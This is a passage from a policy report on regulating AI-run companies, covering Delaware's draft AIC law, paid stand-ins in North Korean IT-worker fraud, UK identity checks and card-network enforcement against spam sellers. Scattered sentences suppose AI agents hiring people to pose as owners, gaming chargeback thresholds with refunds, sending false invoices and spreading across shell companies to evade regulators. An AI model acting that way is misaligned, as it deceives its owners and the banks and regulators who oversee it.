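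Subchapter VI of the chapter on AICs covers dissolution and what comes after it. An AIC dissolves when its owner decides, when its operating agreement provides for it, or when it has no member. An AIC therefore can't continue without an owner, although an owner that is itself a company can exist indefinitely. A creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General can also ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC that is short of capital, acts unlawfully or outside its purpose, or has had no AI agent for 30 days. While an AIC has no agent, its owner has to run the business until it designates a new one.

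After dissolution, the owner must settle the AIC's affairs, and the court can appoint a receiver for cause. The business may keep operating for a reasonable time if that preserves the value of its assets. If the AIC publishes a notice, people with unknown or later claims have three years to sue. They can collect from whatever the AIC still holds, or from the owner up to the amount the owner received after dissolution. They mostly cannot recover money the owner took out earlier, so long as the AIC was adequately capitalised after each payment. Someone whose warehouse burns down a year after the AIC closes may therefore recover very little.

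The three-year period also fits badly with the act's expiry date. The act would expire 36 months after enactment unless the Assembly extended it, so claims against the later AICs would still be open after it had expired. The draft has no clause covering those claims.

None of these powers acts directly on the software. Delaware can dissolve the AIC and order its owner to terminate the agent, but an owner that keeps a copy can run the same business through an ordinary company the next day.

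### Argentina's liable human

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, sent the Senate a bill in May 2026 to create a new category of AI-operated company, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). The bill doesn't require a human boss, but it does require a human legal representative and a human promoter (usually the person who sets a company up) with unlimited liability (Stanciuc, *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, 2026).

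Delaware's draft would require humans who can be reached and would protect the owner's money, whereas Argentina's bill would make a human promoter liable. If that liability covers accidents, the promoter in the warehouse example would owe whatever part of the $2 million the company couldn't cover. The promoter would therefore have a strong reason to monitor the agent or buy good insurance.

Unlimited liability could also deter suitable people from taking the role. A careful person with a house and savings may not accept it for software that nobody supervises, while someone with no assets has little to lose by signing and little with which to pay claims.

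### Could an ordinary LLC already do this?

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued in 2016 that AI-run companies don't need a new statute. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarises his reasoning. An LLC runs mainly on its operating agreement, a private contract that the law lets its members write largely as they like. That agreement can give legal effect to an algorithm's states, for example by committing the company to buy whatever a program selects. The law doesn't have to recognise the program as a person, because the company owns the property and signs the contracts that the program chooses.

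Bayern has also argued for a more radical version, in which the founder then leaves and the LLC continues with no members. But under Delaware's current law, an LLC that loses its last member generally dissolves unless someone joins within a limited time. A ring of companies that own one another might satisfy the letter of that rule, but a judge might refuse to accept it. The modest version, in which a human owner stays but never checks on the company, is much harder to challenge.

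According to Government Technology, Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told the state's AI Commission that an AI system probably could not start an LLC because of the "human touches" in Delaware's rules. This doesn't contradict Bayern, whose program takes over after a human has filed the papers. An LLC needs no board, but a Delaware corporation must have at least one director who is a natural person.

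If Bayern is right, software could still run companies if Delaware rejected the draft, but those companies would not be subject to the draft's label, capital rule or signed record.

### Traceable companies, or too many of them

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) make roughly this case for the draft in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. They think a ban would probably fail and that the activity would move offshore, or to anonymous infrastructure beyond the reach of any court. They argue that a legal form gives victims a defined target and makes an agent's conduct "visible, traceable, and accountable". Both have an interest in the plan. Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing the framework. Patibanda-Sanchez would chair the sandbox committee, and told the AI Commission that a new type of company would be a "huge benefit" to the state's revenues.

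*How to Count AIs* (2026), co-written by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, argues for a legal form because AI agents can copy themselves, split up and disappear, so a victim may not be able to tell which one caused the harm. It proposes the A-corp, a company with human owners that combines legal personhood with a secure governance infrastructure. The infrastructure would tie the acts of many short-lived systems to one lasting company that others can identify and sue. Delaware's draft would create the legal person but little of the infrastructure. The signed record and registration number identify an AIC that follows the rules, but an agent could still act outside the company and omit both.

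Hoel and Aguirre fear that AI-run companies will multiply. In Markovic's scenario, thousands of them register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or Europe. The islands already recognise decentralised autonomous organisations, which run on rules written into blockchain software. When regulators pursue one company, the group files court challenges, moves any assets the regulators could reach to sister companies and forms new companies to hold them.

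*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) points out that governments already have an off switch for AI-run companies, because they can dissolve the companies they create. This works against one company, but it is much weaker against a thousand when registering another costs only a filing fee. A government also can't dissolve a company that another government created.

The sandbox would slow such copying considerably, because each AIC needs its own application, capital and committee approval, and must pay an annual tax of $1,000. But Patibanda-Sanchez has told the AI Commission that the aim is to move AICs from the sandbox into permanent state law if the test goes well. If AICs then no longer needed the committee's approval, forming one would take only paperwork and capital, and the Hoel and Aguirre scenario would apply much better.

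They also worry about deterrence, since nobody can imprison a company. Suppose that breaking a rule earns $100,000 and carries a one-in-five chance of a $1 million fine. The expected fine is $200,000, so a company that could pay the full fine would obey. A company with only $150,000 can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is $30,000 and it would profit from breaking the rule. Managers of human-run companies can make the same calculation, but they also have to consider prison. Delaware's capital rule raises the amount an AIC can lose, which is a good reason to set the minimum high. Argentina's promoter raises that amount further.

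Hoel and Aguirre would instead require every company that forms or operates in a jurisdiction to have at least one identifiable human who has real control over it and is responsible for what it does. Delaware's member representative would not qualify. They also want a national register that links each AI agent to a human supervisor, and a ban on AI reasoning that people can't read. They admit they haven't worked out how far a country could restrict companies formed elsewhere, or how to stop people from taking money to act as the responsible human. These are the two most obvious ways around the rule, so it would probably work best on owners who already intend to act responsibly.

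Some existing law helps. Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim for harm by arguing that the AI acted on its own. If an agent commits fraud, an owner who gave it only a profit target can't escape a Californian lawsuit just by saying that nobody ordered the fraud. The bans on AI personhood in at least four other states help less, because the legal person would be the company, not the AI. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) opposes legal personality for AI systems partly because people could hide behind "synthetic fronts", but people can already hide behind ordinary companies.

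The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since a state could label AI-run companies and also require each to have a responsible human. The traceability argument is weak mainly because forming an AIC is voluntary. An owner who wants legal certainty or an exemption from some rule might apply, but an owner with something to hide would do better with an ordinary LLC.

Congress may act before Delaware does. On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, asking for documents on safety assessments and industry involvement. According to TechSpot, Comer warned that the investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. The governor's office was reviewing the letter.

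### What a registry sees today

An ordinary Delaware LLC tells the state far less than an AIC would.

| | Ordinary Delaware LLC | AIC under the draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company name and registered agent | Public | Public |
| Owner | Not on the certificate | Public, but may be another company |
| Line of business | Not on the certificate | Public |
| Whether an AI agent runs it | Not on the certificate | Public, and part of the company's name |
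| A human contact | Held by the registered agent | Held by the registered agent |
| Minimum capital | None | Set by the Secretary of State |

The registry checks that the form is complete and takes the fee. It doesn't investigate whether the business is real, and it has few grounds to reject a filing unless it is defective. If software already runs some Delaware LLCs, the state can't tell from their certificates.

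Congress tried to fill part of this gap with the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021. It required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a branch of the US Treasury. A beneficial owner was any human who ultimately owned at least 25% of the company or had substantial control over it. An LLC run by software would still have had to name the person who owned it. The reports were confidential, but law enforcement could consult them.

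Companies began reporting their owners in January 2024. In March 2025, FinCEN issued an interim rule that exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies that register to do business in a US state still had to report, and they could leave out American owners. So a company from the Marshall Islands that registered in Delaware would have to name its foreign owners, while one formed in Delaware would not. The exemption is a Treasury rule and not part of the Act, so the Treasury could bring the reports back without a new law. Unless it does, a Delaware LLC's bank will often be the first outsider to ask who owns it.

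## Paid stand-ins for the required human: the North Korean IT workers

Delaware's draft, Argentina's bill and the proposal from Hoel and Aguirre all require a named human for an AI-run company, and banks ask for one too. An owner who wants to stay hidden can pay somebody else to be that human. The best evidence on how this works comes from ordinary employment. North Korea has sent thousands of IT workers abroad to take remote jobs at Western companies under other people's names, and the workers pay Americans to help them appear to live in the United States. US sanctions forbid nearly all business with North Korea, so an employer that knew who the workers were would have had to turn them down.

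The employer has the same problem as a bank whose customer is an automated firm. Each checks someone it never meets, and somebody else may be in control. The comparison isn't exact, because in the employer's case the hidden party is a person doing a job.

### One house in Arizona

Christina Chapman, who lived in a suburb of Phoenix, helped North Korean IT workers from October 2020 to October 2023. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) reports that the workers used the stolen identities of 68 Americans, got jobs at 309 US companies and two international ones, and brought in more than $17 million. Employers mailed work laptops to Chapman's house, and she kept them running there so that people abroad could use them. She also received wages in her own bank accounts and passed them on. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to 102 months in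 prison.

Gerut (2025), in *An American who helped North Korean IT workers rake in $17.1 million*, adds that Chapman became so busy that she hired two assistants. She told the FBI she had no idea North Korea was involved. Gerut also cites a United Nations estimate that the workers earn North Korea up to $600 million a year. Chapman's group averaged under $6 million a year, about 1% of that estimate, even though hers is one of the largest cases US prosecutors have charged. The court cases may therefore be a poor guide to the helpers nobody has caught.

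### What the checks saw

Most of the checks were accurate about what they tested. An FBI agent said in FOX 10 Phoenix's report *Christina Chapman* that employers looked at their login records, saw a US address and had no reason for doubt. The laptop was in fact in the United States. The last column of this table is an inference from how the scheme worked.

| Check | What it seemed to confirm | Who was placed to notice a problem |
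| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity documents | The name belongs to a real American | The real American, if anyone had asked |
| Login records | The laptop is in the United States | Security staff who look for remote-control software |
| Delivery of the laptop | The employee has a US home | A parcel carrier bringing dozens of laptops to one house |
| Payroll | The wages went to a US account | A bank receiving several people's wages in one account |
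| Tax and social security records | A real taxpayer earned the wages | The taxpayer, on receiving a bill for them |

According to the Justice Department's *Arizona Woman Pleads Guilty*, the workers in Chapman's case often got their jobs through staffing companies. Employers probably assumed that the staffing companies had vetted them properly.

The IRS's *Charges and seizures brought in fraud scheme aimed at denying revenue* (2024) alleges that Chapman's group also caused false information to reach the Department of Homeland Security more than 100 times and created false tax liabilities for more than 35 people. One of the identity theft victims in Gerut's account couldn't get unemployment benefits because the records showed that they had a job. The tax and benefit records therefore did contain the contradiction, but the victim was harmed before anyone traced the cause. The workers also tried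 three times to get jobs at two government agencies and mostly failed, presumably because agencies vet people harder than most companies do.

Officials did not explain what first led them to Chapman's house when they announced the charges and the sentence, so it is hard to know which check exposed her. A bank may have reported her, but US law requires banks to keep suspicious activity reports confidential, so the public would not normally find out. The FBI searched the house three years after the scheme began and arrested her seven months later.

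Other schemes lasted about as long. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* covers two helpers sentenced in May 2026. Matthew Knoot hosted laptops in Nashville for 13 months until the FBI searched his home. Erick Prince's company supplied supposedly certified IT workers for four years.

In the newest large case, prosecutors charged 14 people in October 2026 over jobs at more than 70 US companies. They say the hiring ran from 2019 to July 2025, according to the Justice Department (2026). In September the FBI also acted against more than 40 homes in Texas and seized about 187 devices. In this case the department does name an outside source of help, CrowdStrike, a security company that watches its customers' networks for signs of these workers. CrowdStrike checks for them after hiring, which is probably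 why it could find people who had already passed the earlier checks.

The Texas homes held fewer than five devices each on average, while Chapman's held more than 90 laptops. This fits the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026), which warns that the workers now spread their laptops over more homes so that they lose less in any one raid. It also reports that they change bank accounts and addresses unusually often, partly because companies keep banning them. When a bank closes such an account, it protects itself, but the worker opens another elsewhere.

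### A real person who is not in control

An identity check can establish that a person exists and that whoever presents the passport owns it. A careful check would often have caught workers using stolen identities, but it would have missed those using names lent to them by three men in Georgia.

Audricus Phagnasay, Jason Salazar and Alexander Travis, then a serving soldier, stood in for North Korean IT workers from 2019 to 2022, according to the Justice Department, which announced their guilty pleas in November 2025. Salazar and Travis also took drug tests for the workers. The employers had genuine documents and a drug test from a real American, but they did not know who was doing the work. The jobs paid about $1.28 million in salaries. Phagnasay received at least $3,450, Salazar $4,500 and Travis $51,397, together about 5% of the total.

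Better checks that a person exists seem to have increased the demand for paid stand-ins. According to the FBI notice, the workers are turning to paid helpers to get round improved detection, and Americans now appear on camera, sit interviews and submit fingerprints for them. Some workers also pass the job itself to freelancers in South Asia or West Africa, so the employer may be two steps removed from whoever is writing its software.

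The shell companies in these cases come closest to an automated firm. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes how Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang of New Jersey created companies such as Hopana Tech LLC, along with bank accounts for them. The companies had no employees or operations, but they made the workers look like staff of real US businesses, and the companies' accounts received millions of dollars. A registry would have found nothing wrong with the filings, because the founders were real people in New Jersey.

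Checking who is in control is much harder than checking that a person exists. The FBI recommends verifying identity throughout a person's employment and combining many weak signs, since no single one is reliable. It admits that aggressive checks would also flag many legitimate employees. A helper who took one drug test can take another, though each extra appearance costs the hidden party money and gives the helper a chance to make a mistake.

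Where the money goes is probably a better sign of a stand-in. In all these cases, the named person kept a small part and sent most of the rest abroad. A bank that sees a company's supposed owner take a flat monthly fee while the profits go to a stranger has good reason to ask who the stranger is. This check would work less well on an automated firm that keeps its profits in the business or spends them on computing, since it may not pay a hidden owner for years.

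A bank or regulator could also test whether the named person can stop the firm. It could call without warning and watch as they try to halt the AI agent's payments. Someone who really controls the business should be able to do this within minutes. A stand-in would have to contact the owner first, unless the owner had given them the means to do so, in which case they have some control.

### Signing for an automated firm

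Standing in for an automated firm could be easier than what Chapman did. Her house was full of laptops with notes naming the company and the stolen identity. A person who fronts a company might only need to show a passport, sign some forms and answer an occasional call. Delaware's member representative has to be reachable but needn't understand the business, and would leave even less for investigators to find.

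Paying a stand-in may also be legal. The American helpers in these cases pleaded guilty to crimes such as wire fraud conspiracy, and the people they helped were lying to employers. Someone who is paid to become the director of a lawful company under their own name usually commits no crime, and many firms sell this service. The stand-in commits a crime by giving a false answer on a form that requires the company to disclose who controls it. If no form requires that information, as with an ordinary Delaware LLC's certificate, there is no false statement to prosecute.

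Finding willing people doesn't look difficult. According to the FBI, the workers advertise simple tasks as freelance work on well-known job boards and look for Americans in financial difficulty. An AI agent could do the same, since Luna has already recruited staff for Andon Labs' shop. None of Andon Labs' agents is known to have hired anyone to pose as an owner or director, but the steps are similar to recruiting staff. An agent with a profit target might take them without its owner knowing if a form required a human.

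### Making it expensive to stand in

The obvious way to deter stand-ins is to punish them heavily, and prosecutors in Chapman's case asked for a long sentence for this reason. The helpers' fees were small compared with the penalties.

| Helper | Earned by the workers | Paid to the helper | Prison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chapman | Over $17 million | $176,850 (about 1%) | 102 months |
| The two Wangs and four others | Over $5 million | Nearly $700,000 (about 14%) | 108 and 92 months for the Wangs |
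| Prince | Over $943,000, shared with others' clients | $89,000 (about 9%) | 18 months |
| Knoot | Over $250,000 | $15,100 (about 6%) | 18 months |

Knoot also had to forfeit the $15,100 and pay the employers the same amount again. Those terms are terrible for anyone who expects to be caught, but someone who would pay $150,000 to avoid 18 months in prison would still find Knoot's deal worthwhile if they put the chance of getting caught below about 8%. At current sentence lengths, catching more helpers would probably deter people better than longer sentences would. The Justice Department counted Knoot and Prince as the seventh and eighth such helpers sentenced in five months, which is faster than before but still few compared with the 40 homes in Texas.

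Unlimited liability, as in Argentina's bill, doesn't deter people who have no money, but prison can. However, jailing someone for a fraud that an AI agent committed without their knowledge would be unfair, and very hard in most legal systems. A law could instead punish the stand-in for falsely stating who controls the firm. The stand-in certainly knows that statement is false, and prosecutors wouldn't have to reconstruct what the agent did.

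Another approach is to limit how many companies one person can front. India generally allows a person 20 directorships and Ireland 25, with exceptions, while the UK has no general limit. Under a cap of 20, the owner of a thousand AI-run companies would need at least 50 directors. Hiring them would cost money, but the owner's bigger problem is that any of them could go to the police. A cap would therefore bring back a few of the potential informers that a firm loses when it has no employees. A cap works only if the registry can tell when the same person is behind several filings, which it can't do if it accepts any name on a form.

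### Compulsory identity checks in the UK

The UK has given its company registry, Companies House, that ability. Since 18 November 2025, directors and "people with significant control" (roughly what other countries call beneficial owners) have had to verify their identities. It is unlawful to act as a director without doing so (Companies House, 2025). Each person who passes gets a personal code, which they must attach to their roles. People already on the register had a transition period that ended on 17 November 2026.

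Identity verification at Companies House has had mixed results so far. The government announcement *Progress made in cleaning up Companies House register* says nearly 4 million people have verified and linked their appointments. The accountancy firm Hillier Hopkins' *Has Companies House ID verification worked?* puts the number who have to verify at 6 to 7 million. Companies House sent 983,000 letters to businesses that had not complied from November 2025 to May 2026, according to a freedom of information response cited in Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House’s identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026). The register lists about 5.5 million companies.

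Much of this non-compliance is probably due to confusion. Law Debenture's *Companies House and ECCTA*, from a company that handles such filings for clients, reports that only 47% of directors had included their codes in the annual confirmation statement, and that the share of statements filed on time had fallen to 55%. Someone who is both a director and a person with significant control has to supply a code for each role, and ICAEW's *Companies House cracks down on ID non-compliance*, from the accountants' professional body, notes that people easily overlook the second one. A fraudster who ignores the rule is hard to spot among hundreds of thousands of ordinary business owners who also haven't complied.

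That should change as the honest people catch up. Law Debenture's *Millions of directors still unverified* reports that Companies House wants every company to have complied, or to be on the way to compliance or enforcement, by the end of the 2026-27 financial year. The transition ended less than three weeks ago, so it is too early to know how hard Companies House will pursue companies that still haven't complied.

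Even with full compliance, the UK system would confirm only that the people named are who they claim to be. That should make it harder to register a company in a stolen name, which is how most of the workers in Chapman's case got their jobs. The three men in Georgia would have passed. A hidden owner can still put forward one willing person as both director and person with significant control, but investigators would then have a real person to ask where the money went and who told them to sign.

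Companies House will extend verification in a later phase to people who file documents on a company's behalf, according to its *Equality impact assessment for identity verification*. An AI agent has no identity to verify, so it would need a verified human to file for it or would have to use that human's login. Companies House would have trouble telling whether the human or the agent had filed, just as the 309 employers in the Chapman case had trouble telling who was using their laptops.

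## Card payments: how spam merchants lost their banks

A verified director can get an automated firm onto the register, but the firm still has to collect its customers' money, which online mostly means taking cards. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) mentions a large online pharmacy that earned over 95% of its revenue through the card networks, so losing its card account would have nearly closed it. Between 2010 and 2012, researchers based mainly at the University of California, San Diego, watched businesses that used spam to sell pills, fake watches and pirated software lose their card accounts. People, not AI agents, ran these businesses, but they hid, spread their operations over several countries and quickly replaced most of what they lost, as a group of badly behaved automated firms might.

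### From the card to the merchant

Suppose a customer pays $50 by card for one of the electric heaters. The firm's website sends the card number and the price to a payment processor, a company that handles the technical side for the acquiring bank. The request goes through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the issuing bank, which gave the customer the card. The issuing bank can check the amount, the customer's balance, the merchant's country and a four-digit code for its business type. It approves or refuses the payment, often within seconds. Approval only reserves the money, and the banks usually transfer it about a day later.

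| Who | What it sees | How it can stop the merchant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Issuing bank | Its own customer, the amount, the merchant's type, country and bank | By refusing its own customers' payments |
| Card network | Payments to the merchant on its cards, from every issuing bank | By fining or expelling the acquiring bank |
| Acquiring bank | The merchant's application, sales, refunds and disputes | By closing the account |
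| Payment processor | The same payments, and often the website | By ending its service |

Normally only the merchant knows what the customer ordered. The others see a shop of a certain type taking $50.

The acquiring bank has the most at stake. Customers can dispute a payment months later, and if the merchant has vanished by then, the bank has to cover the refund, called a chargeback. It therefore charges riskier merchants higher fees. According to McCoy and colleagues, an ordinary shop might pay under 2% of its card sales in fees and a high-risk seller 10% or more. Banks also commonly hold back a tenth of a high-risk seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days.

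If a bank treated the heater importer this way and the importer sold all 2,000 heaters within 90 days, the bank would be holding $10,000. That would be enough to refund 200 customers, but not to rebuild a kitchen after a fire. The bank holds the money to protect itself against refunds, so it would probably never hear about a heater that works for two winters and then catches fire.

### Following spam to the bank

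*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) investigated which part of a spam business was hardest to replace. From August to October 2010, the researchers collected nearly a billion links from seven outside sources of spam data and from spam software that they ran under observation. Their own software then visited websites covering 98% of those links and grouped pages with similar content. The researchers kept only the sites that sold pharmaceuticals, replica luxury goods or software, leaving 69,002 website names.

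Only 45 sales programmes were behind these names. Each programme provided the shop design, took the payments and arranged delivery. The spammers who brought in customers typically earned a commission of 30 to 50%.

The researchers then tried to make 120 purchases, using a different prepaid Visa card each time. The company that issued the cards gave them records showing which bank had collected the money. Banks approved 76 of the payments and completed 56, and 49 of those orders arrived. A programme could spread its operations across several countries. For one order, the website's name came from a Russian registrar, the site ran on a machine in Brazil, and the payment page ran on one in Turkey. A bank in Azerbaijan took the money, and the package arrived from Chennai ten days later.

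The 76 approved payments went through 13 banks. The spam for these goods advertised 69,002 websites, but three of the 13 banks served the programmes behind more than 95% of it, and one, Azerigazbank in Azerbaijan, served those behind over 60%. These shares measure spam rather than sales, so they overstate the importance of programmes that sent a lot of spam but sold little. The calculation also assumes that each programme used the same bank for all its sites, which the test purchases contradicted only twice.

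A seller that lost its bank also had far fewer replacements to choose from. The figures in this table come from the two studies.

| What the seller loses | Where it can find another | Time and cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Website name | About 900 registrars | Minutes; under $1 each in bulk |
| Web hosting | Thousands of companies, or millions of hijacked computers | On demand; from about $30 a month |
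| Card account | The few banks that accept high-risk sellers | At least five days, often weeks; set-up fees and the money the old bank keeps |

An acquiring bank investigates a merchant before accepting it, because the bank takes on a liability that can outlast the merchant and it can be fined for a bad choice. Many banks won't accept spam merchants at any price. A hosting company, by contrast, rents out a machine and loses little if the customer turns out to be dishonest.

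Levchenko and colleagues kept placing orders for another four months. Many programmes stayed with their bank, and most of those that moved went to another bank on the original list. Only one new bank appeared, though three of the larger pharmacy programmes moved to it. The researchers proposed that American issuing banks refuse certain types of payment to the listed banks. They thought a few test purchases could update the list faster than sellers could find new banks.

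### What happened when brand owners complained

Visa and brand owners then put pressure on the acquiring banks instead. In June 2011 Visa classified online pharmacies as high-risk, raised its fines and required a bank to have $100 million in equity before it signed new high-risk online merchants. Visa could expel banks that didn't comply. Brand owners also negotiated a faster way to complain, with help from the White House. A brand owner would buy its own product from a suspicious site and send the evidence to the card network, which would identify the acquiring bank and tell it to deal with the merchant or face a fine.

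McCoy and colleagues could measure the effect because they were already buying from these sellers. Over two years they attempted 676 orders from 40 programmes, and 429 went through, with payments going to 30 banks. They also obtained the dates of about 170 complaints. In all but a few cases, the account that a brand owner complained about disappeared within 30 days.

Accounts also disappear for other reasons, so the study compared what the programmes did next with and without a complaint.

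| After the account disappeared | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programme took payments at the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Programme took payments at another bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

About four in five programmes came back after a complaint, nearly always at a different bank. Complaints very often led programmes to change banks, but overall they were hardly more effective than ordinary turnover at shutting programmes down.

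The average combines two trades with very different results. Purchases stopped for good in 6 of 16 cases after complaints about software sellers, but in only 4 of 32 after complaints about pharmacies, a lower share than among pharmacies that nobody had complained about. These numbers are small, and some sellers may have recognised the researchers and turned them away. But messages among the sellers support the difference. In November 2011 one software programme told its spammers that it was closing while it looked for a new bank, and a forum member soon reported that all such programmes had closed.

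The software campaign worked because one large manufacturer pursued every programme and then every new account, until banks had no reason to accept another application. The pharmacies were bigger and more profitable, and brand owners pursued them less thoroughly, but the pharmacies still suffered. One of their advertisers wrote, "Visa is burning us with napalm".

A test purchase cost a few tens of dollars, while a programme that had to leave its bank probably forfeited the money the bank had held back, in many cases more than $1 million. Google (2015), which had helped to fund the earlier study, counted this work among its academic partners' successes. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, found that the same approach could also limit services that knock websites offline for a fee.

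### How the sellers adapted

Some sellers tried to keep out test buyers. Fourteen pharmacy programmes telephoned customers before taking their money, and a few demanded a scan of an identity document. These checks badly hurt the sellers' own business, and one advertiser said that only about 10% of orders were going through after such a rule came in.

Two programmes that sold pirated software stopped selling the complaining manufacturer's products. They kept their banks while still selling pirated copies of other companies' software, because only a brand's owner could complain about sales of its products.

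This seriously limits card payments as a check on automated firms. The heater importer copies nobody's brand, so no large company has both the right to complain and the money to keep complaining. Its victims are households that each bought one bad heater. A product safety regulator could instead buy a heater, test it and, if it fails, take the payment record to the card network, whose rules already forbid illegal sales. Officials who ask banks to drop a customer raise legal problems, but a failed safety test would put the regulator in a fairly strong position.

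Other sellers disguised their business. In 2010 about 10% of the pharmacy payments carried the wrong code for the type of merchant. After Visa singled out the pharmacy codes, that share rose to almost 50% over the study's last eight months and nearly 70% in the final two. One software programme took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency. The card networks' success in refusing pharmacies had made the remaining ones harder to identify. But a bank that discovered a disguise would often close the account without waiting for a brand owner to act.

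In 2012, a few programmes tried PayPal or Bitcoin, without much success, because customers wanted to pay by card. Firms now have better ways to take money outside the card networks, notably stablecoins.

### Remembering who lost an account

Mastercard keeps a list called MATCH, and Visa has a similar screening service, to make it harder for a merchant dropped by one bank to hide this from the next. Acquiring banks add merchants to MATCH when they drop them for reasons such as fraud or too many chargebacks, and check it before accepting a new merchant. An entry normally lasts five years and names the main owners as well as the company, so registering a new company doesn't clear the record.

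A new stand-in might get past the list, which contains only names that banks have reported before, not hidden owners who have never appeared on a form. The same AI agent could run ten companies in succession, each with a different person as its owner, and every application would look like a first attempt. Banks could link some of the companies by other traces, such as a shared website design or supplier. Levchenko and colleagues used roughly this method to group 69,002 domain names into 45 programmes.

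A first account is also much easier to get than the spam studies might suggest, because they looked at sellers that banks already considered risky. A new business that sells something ordinary can often start taking cards the same day through a company such as Stripe, which signs up small merchants itself and deals with the acquiring bank for them. Much of the scrutiny comes later, as sales and complaints build up. In Bottleneck Labs' trial, an agent had sent false invoices through Stripe before anyone stopped it. An automated firm that sells heaters would probably get its first account easily, but it would run into difficulty if it lost that account for cause and had to explain why.

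### Agents that buy

The card networks have meanwhile been writing rules for AI agents that shop on a person's behalf. These agents are on the customer's side of the payment rather than the merchant's.

Mastercard announced its scheme, Agent Pay, in April 2025. The scheme requires agents to register and pass verification. *Mastercard Agent Pay explained*, published by Eco, which sells its own payment products, describes the steps. The cardholder enrols an agent through the issuing bank and sets limits, such as how much it may spend, at which merchants and for how long. Mastercard then issues a token, a substitute card number that works only within those limits. The agent presents the token at checkout, and the network checks the limits before approving the payment.

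Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. Visa vets each agent and gives it a digital key, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. The agent uses the key to sign its requests to a shop's website. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains that the shop checks the signature with a matching public key to confirm that an approved agent sent the request and that nobody altered it on the way. The signature also indicates whether the agent wants to look at a product or buy it, but the payment is a separate step.

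Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) focuses on proving what the customer wanted. *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, by Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues, describes AP2's signed "mandates", which record the user's instructions to the agent and the final approval of a particular purchase. No court has yet had to decide how much such a record proves.

These schemes are growing quickly. Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in live use in October 2026 and expected the number to double within months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026). In June, Mastercard (2026) introduced a version for agents that pay other agents by card or stablecoin, sometimes in fractions of a cent. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes the networks competing to set the rules for agents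 that pay business invoices.

These schemes could also help investigators when an automated firm is the buyer. If the heater importer's agents paid for hosting, advertising and freight with Mastercard's tokens, the network would have a record of which agent paid whom and within what limits. That record might even show that several supposedly separate companies used the same agent.

But this check works only if the firm takes part. Mastercard's product documents, quoted in PPC Land's *Mastercard bets future payments run through AI agents instead of people*, state that only registered agents can transact, though this rule covers only payments made with the tokens. An agent with an ordinary debit card can still type the number into a checkout page as a person would, and each business in Andon Labs' MMM-Bench had such a card.

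### Rules that expect a person to pay

UK and EU rules generally require "strong customer authentication" for electronic payments, so a card number alone isn't always enough. The payer must supply at least two of three things: something they know, such as a PIN; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) points out that an AI agent can't do this in the usual sense, and that none of the current rules explicitly covers a payer who isn't human.

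The law firm suggests that a person authenticate once and that the agent then carry a token proving it, valid for a limited time and purpose. That seems workable, but a token issued days earlier is evidence only that the cardholder wanted the agent to buy a heater within some limit, whereas a fingerprint at the checkout is evidence that they wanted this heater at this price. Mastercard warns that valid credentials may still be "misaligned with intent".

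Banks' fraud alarms have a similar problem. Freshfields notes that many of them go off when an account makes a lot of payments in quick succession, because thieves do that. Agents do it too, for legitimate reasons. If banks relax the alarms for agents, they will need another way to detect a thief, or a faulty agent that keeps repeating the same order.

US law leaves open who pays for such mistakes. Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, defines an unauthorised transfer as one started by someone other than the consumer without "actual authority". Klungness and colleagues say it is unresolved whether giving an agent access to an account authorises the payments it makes, and what happens if the agent breaks its instructions. These protections generally do not cover business accounts anyway, so an automated firm whose agent overspends probably has to rely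 on its contract with the bank.

### Firms that sell

These checks don't show who runs the shop. When a household buys a heater, the authentication rules test whether the household is really paying, and Visa's protocol tests whether its shopping agent is genuine. Even if the buyer uses an agent, the merchant's processor receives a token that looks much like an ordinary card number. The acquiring bank sees another $50 sale and cannot tell from the payment whether people or AI agents run the shop.

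The older merchant checks therefore govern an automated firm as a seller: the application, the business code, the chargebacks, the money held back and the list of dropped merchants. Without any new technology, the acquiring bank could also ask on the application whether a person reads complaints, and require the name of someone who can halt sales. A card network could make such questions compulsory for all its banks without waiting for a legislature, much as Visa did with its conditions for online pharmacies in 2011.

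Firms would have an incentive to lie if an honest answer brought higher fees, as the pharmacies' false codes show. Chargebacks are harder to fake, but a seller can hold them down by refunding customers who complain. McCoy and colleagues cite research on sellers of fake antivirus software who used refunds to keep chargebacks just below the level that would alarm the card networks. An AI agent could do this very precisely, and each refunded customer would have little reason to tell the bank. An unannounced test purchase avoids that problem, provided that the buyer also tests the product.

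## Bank supervision: TD Bank, Operation Choke Point and NRA v. Vullo

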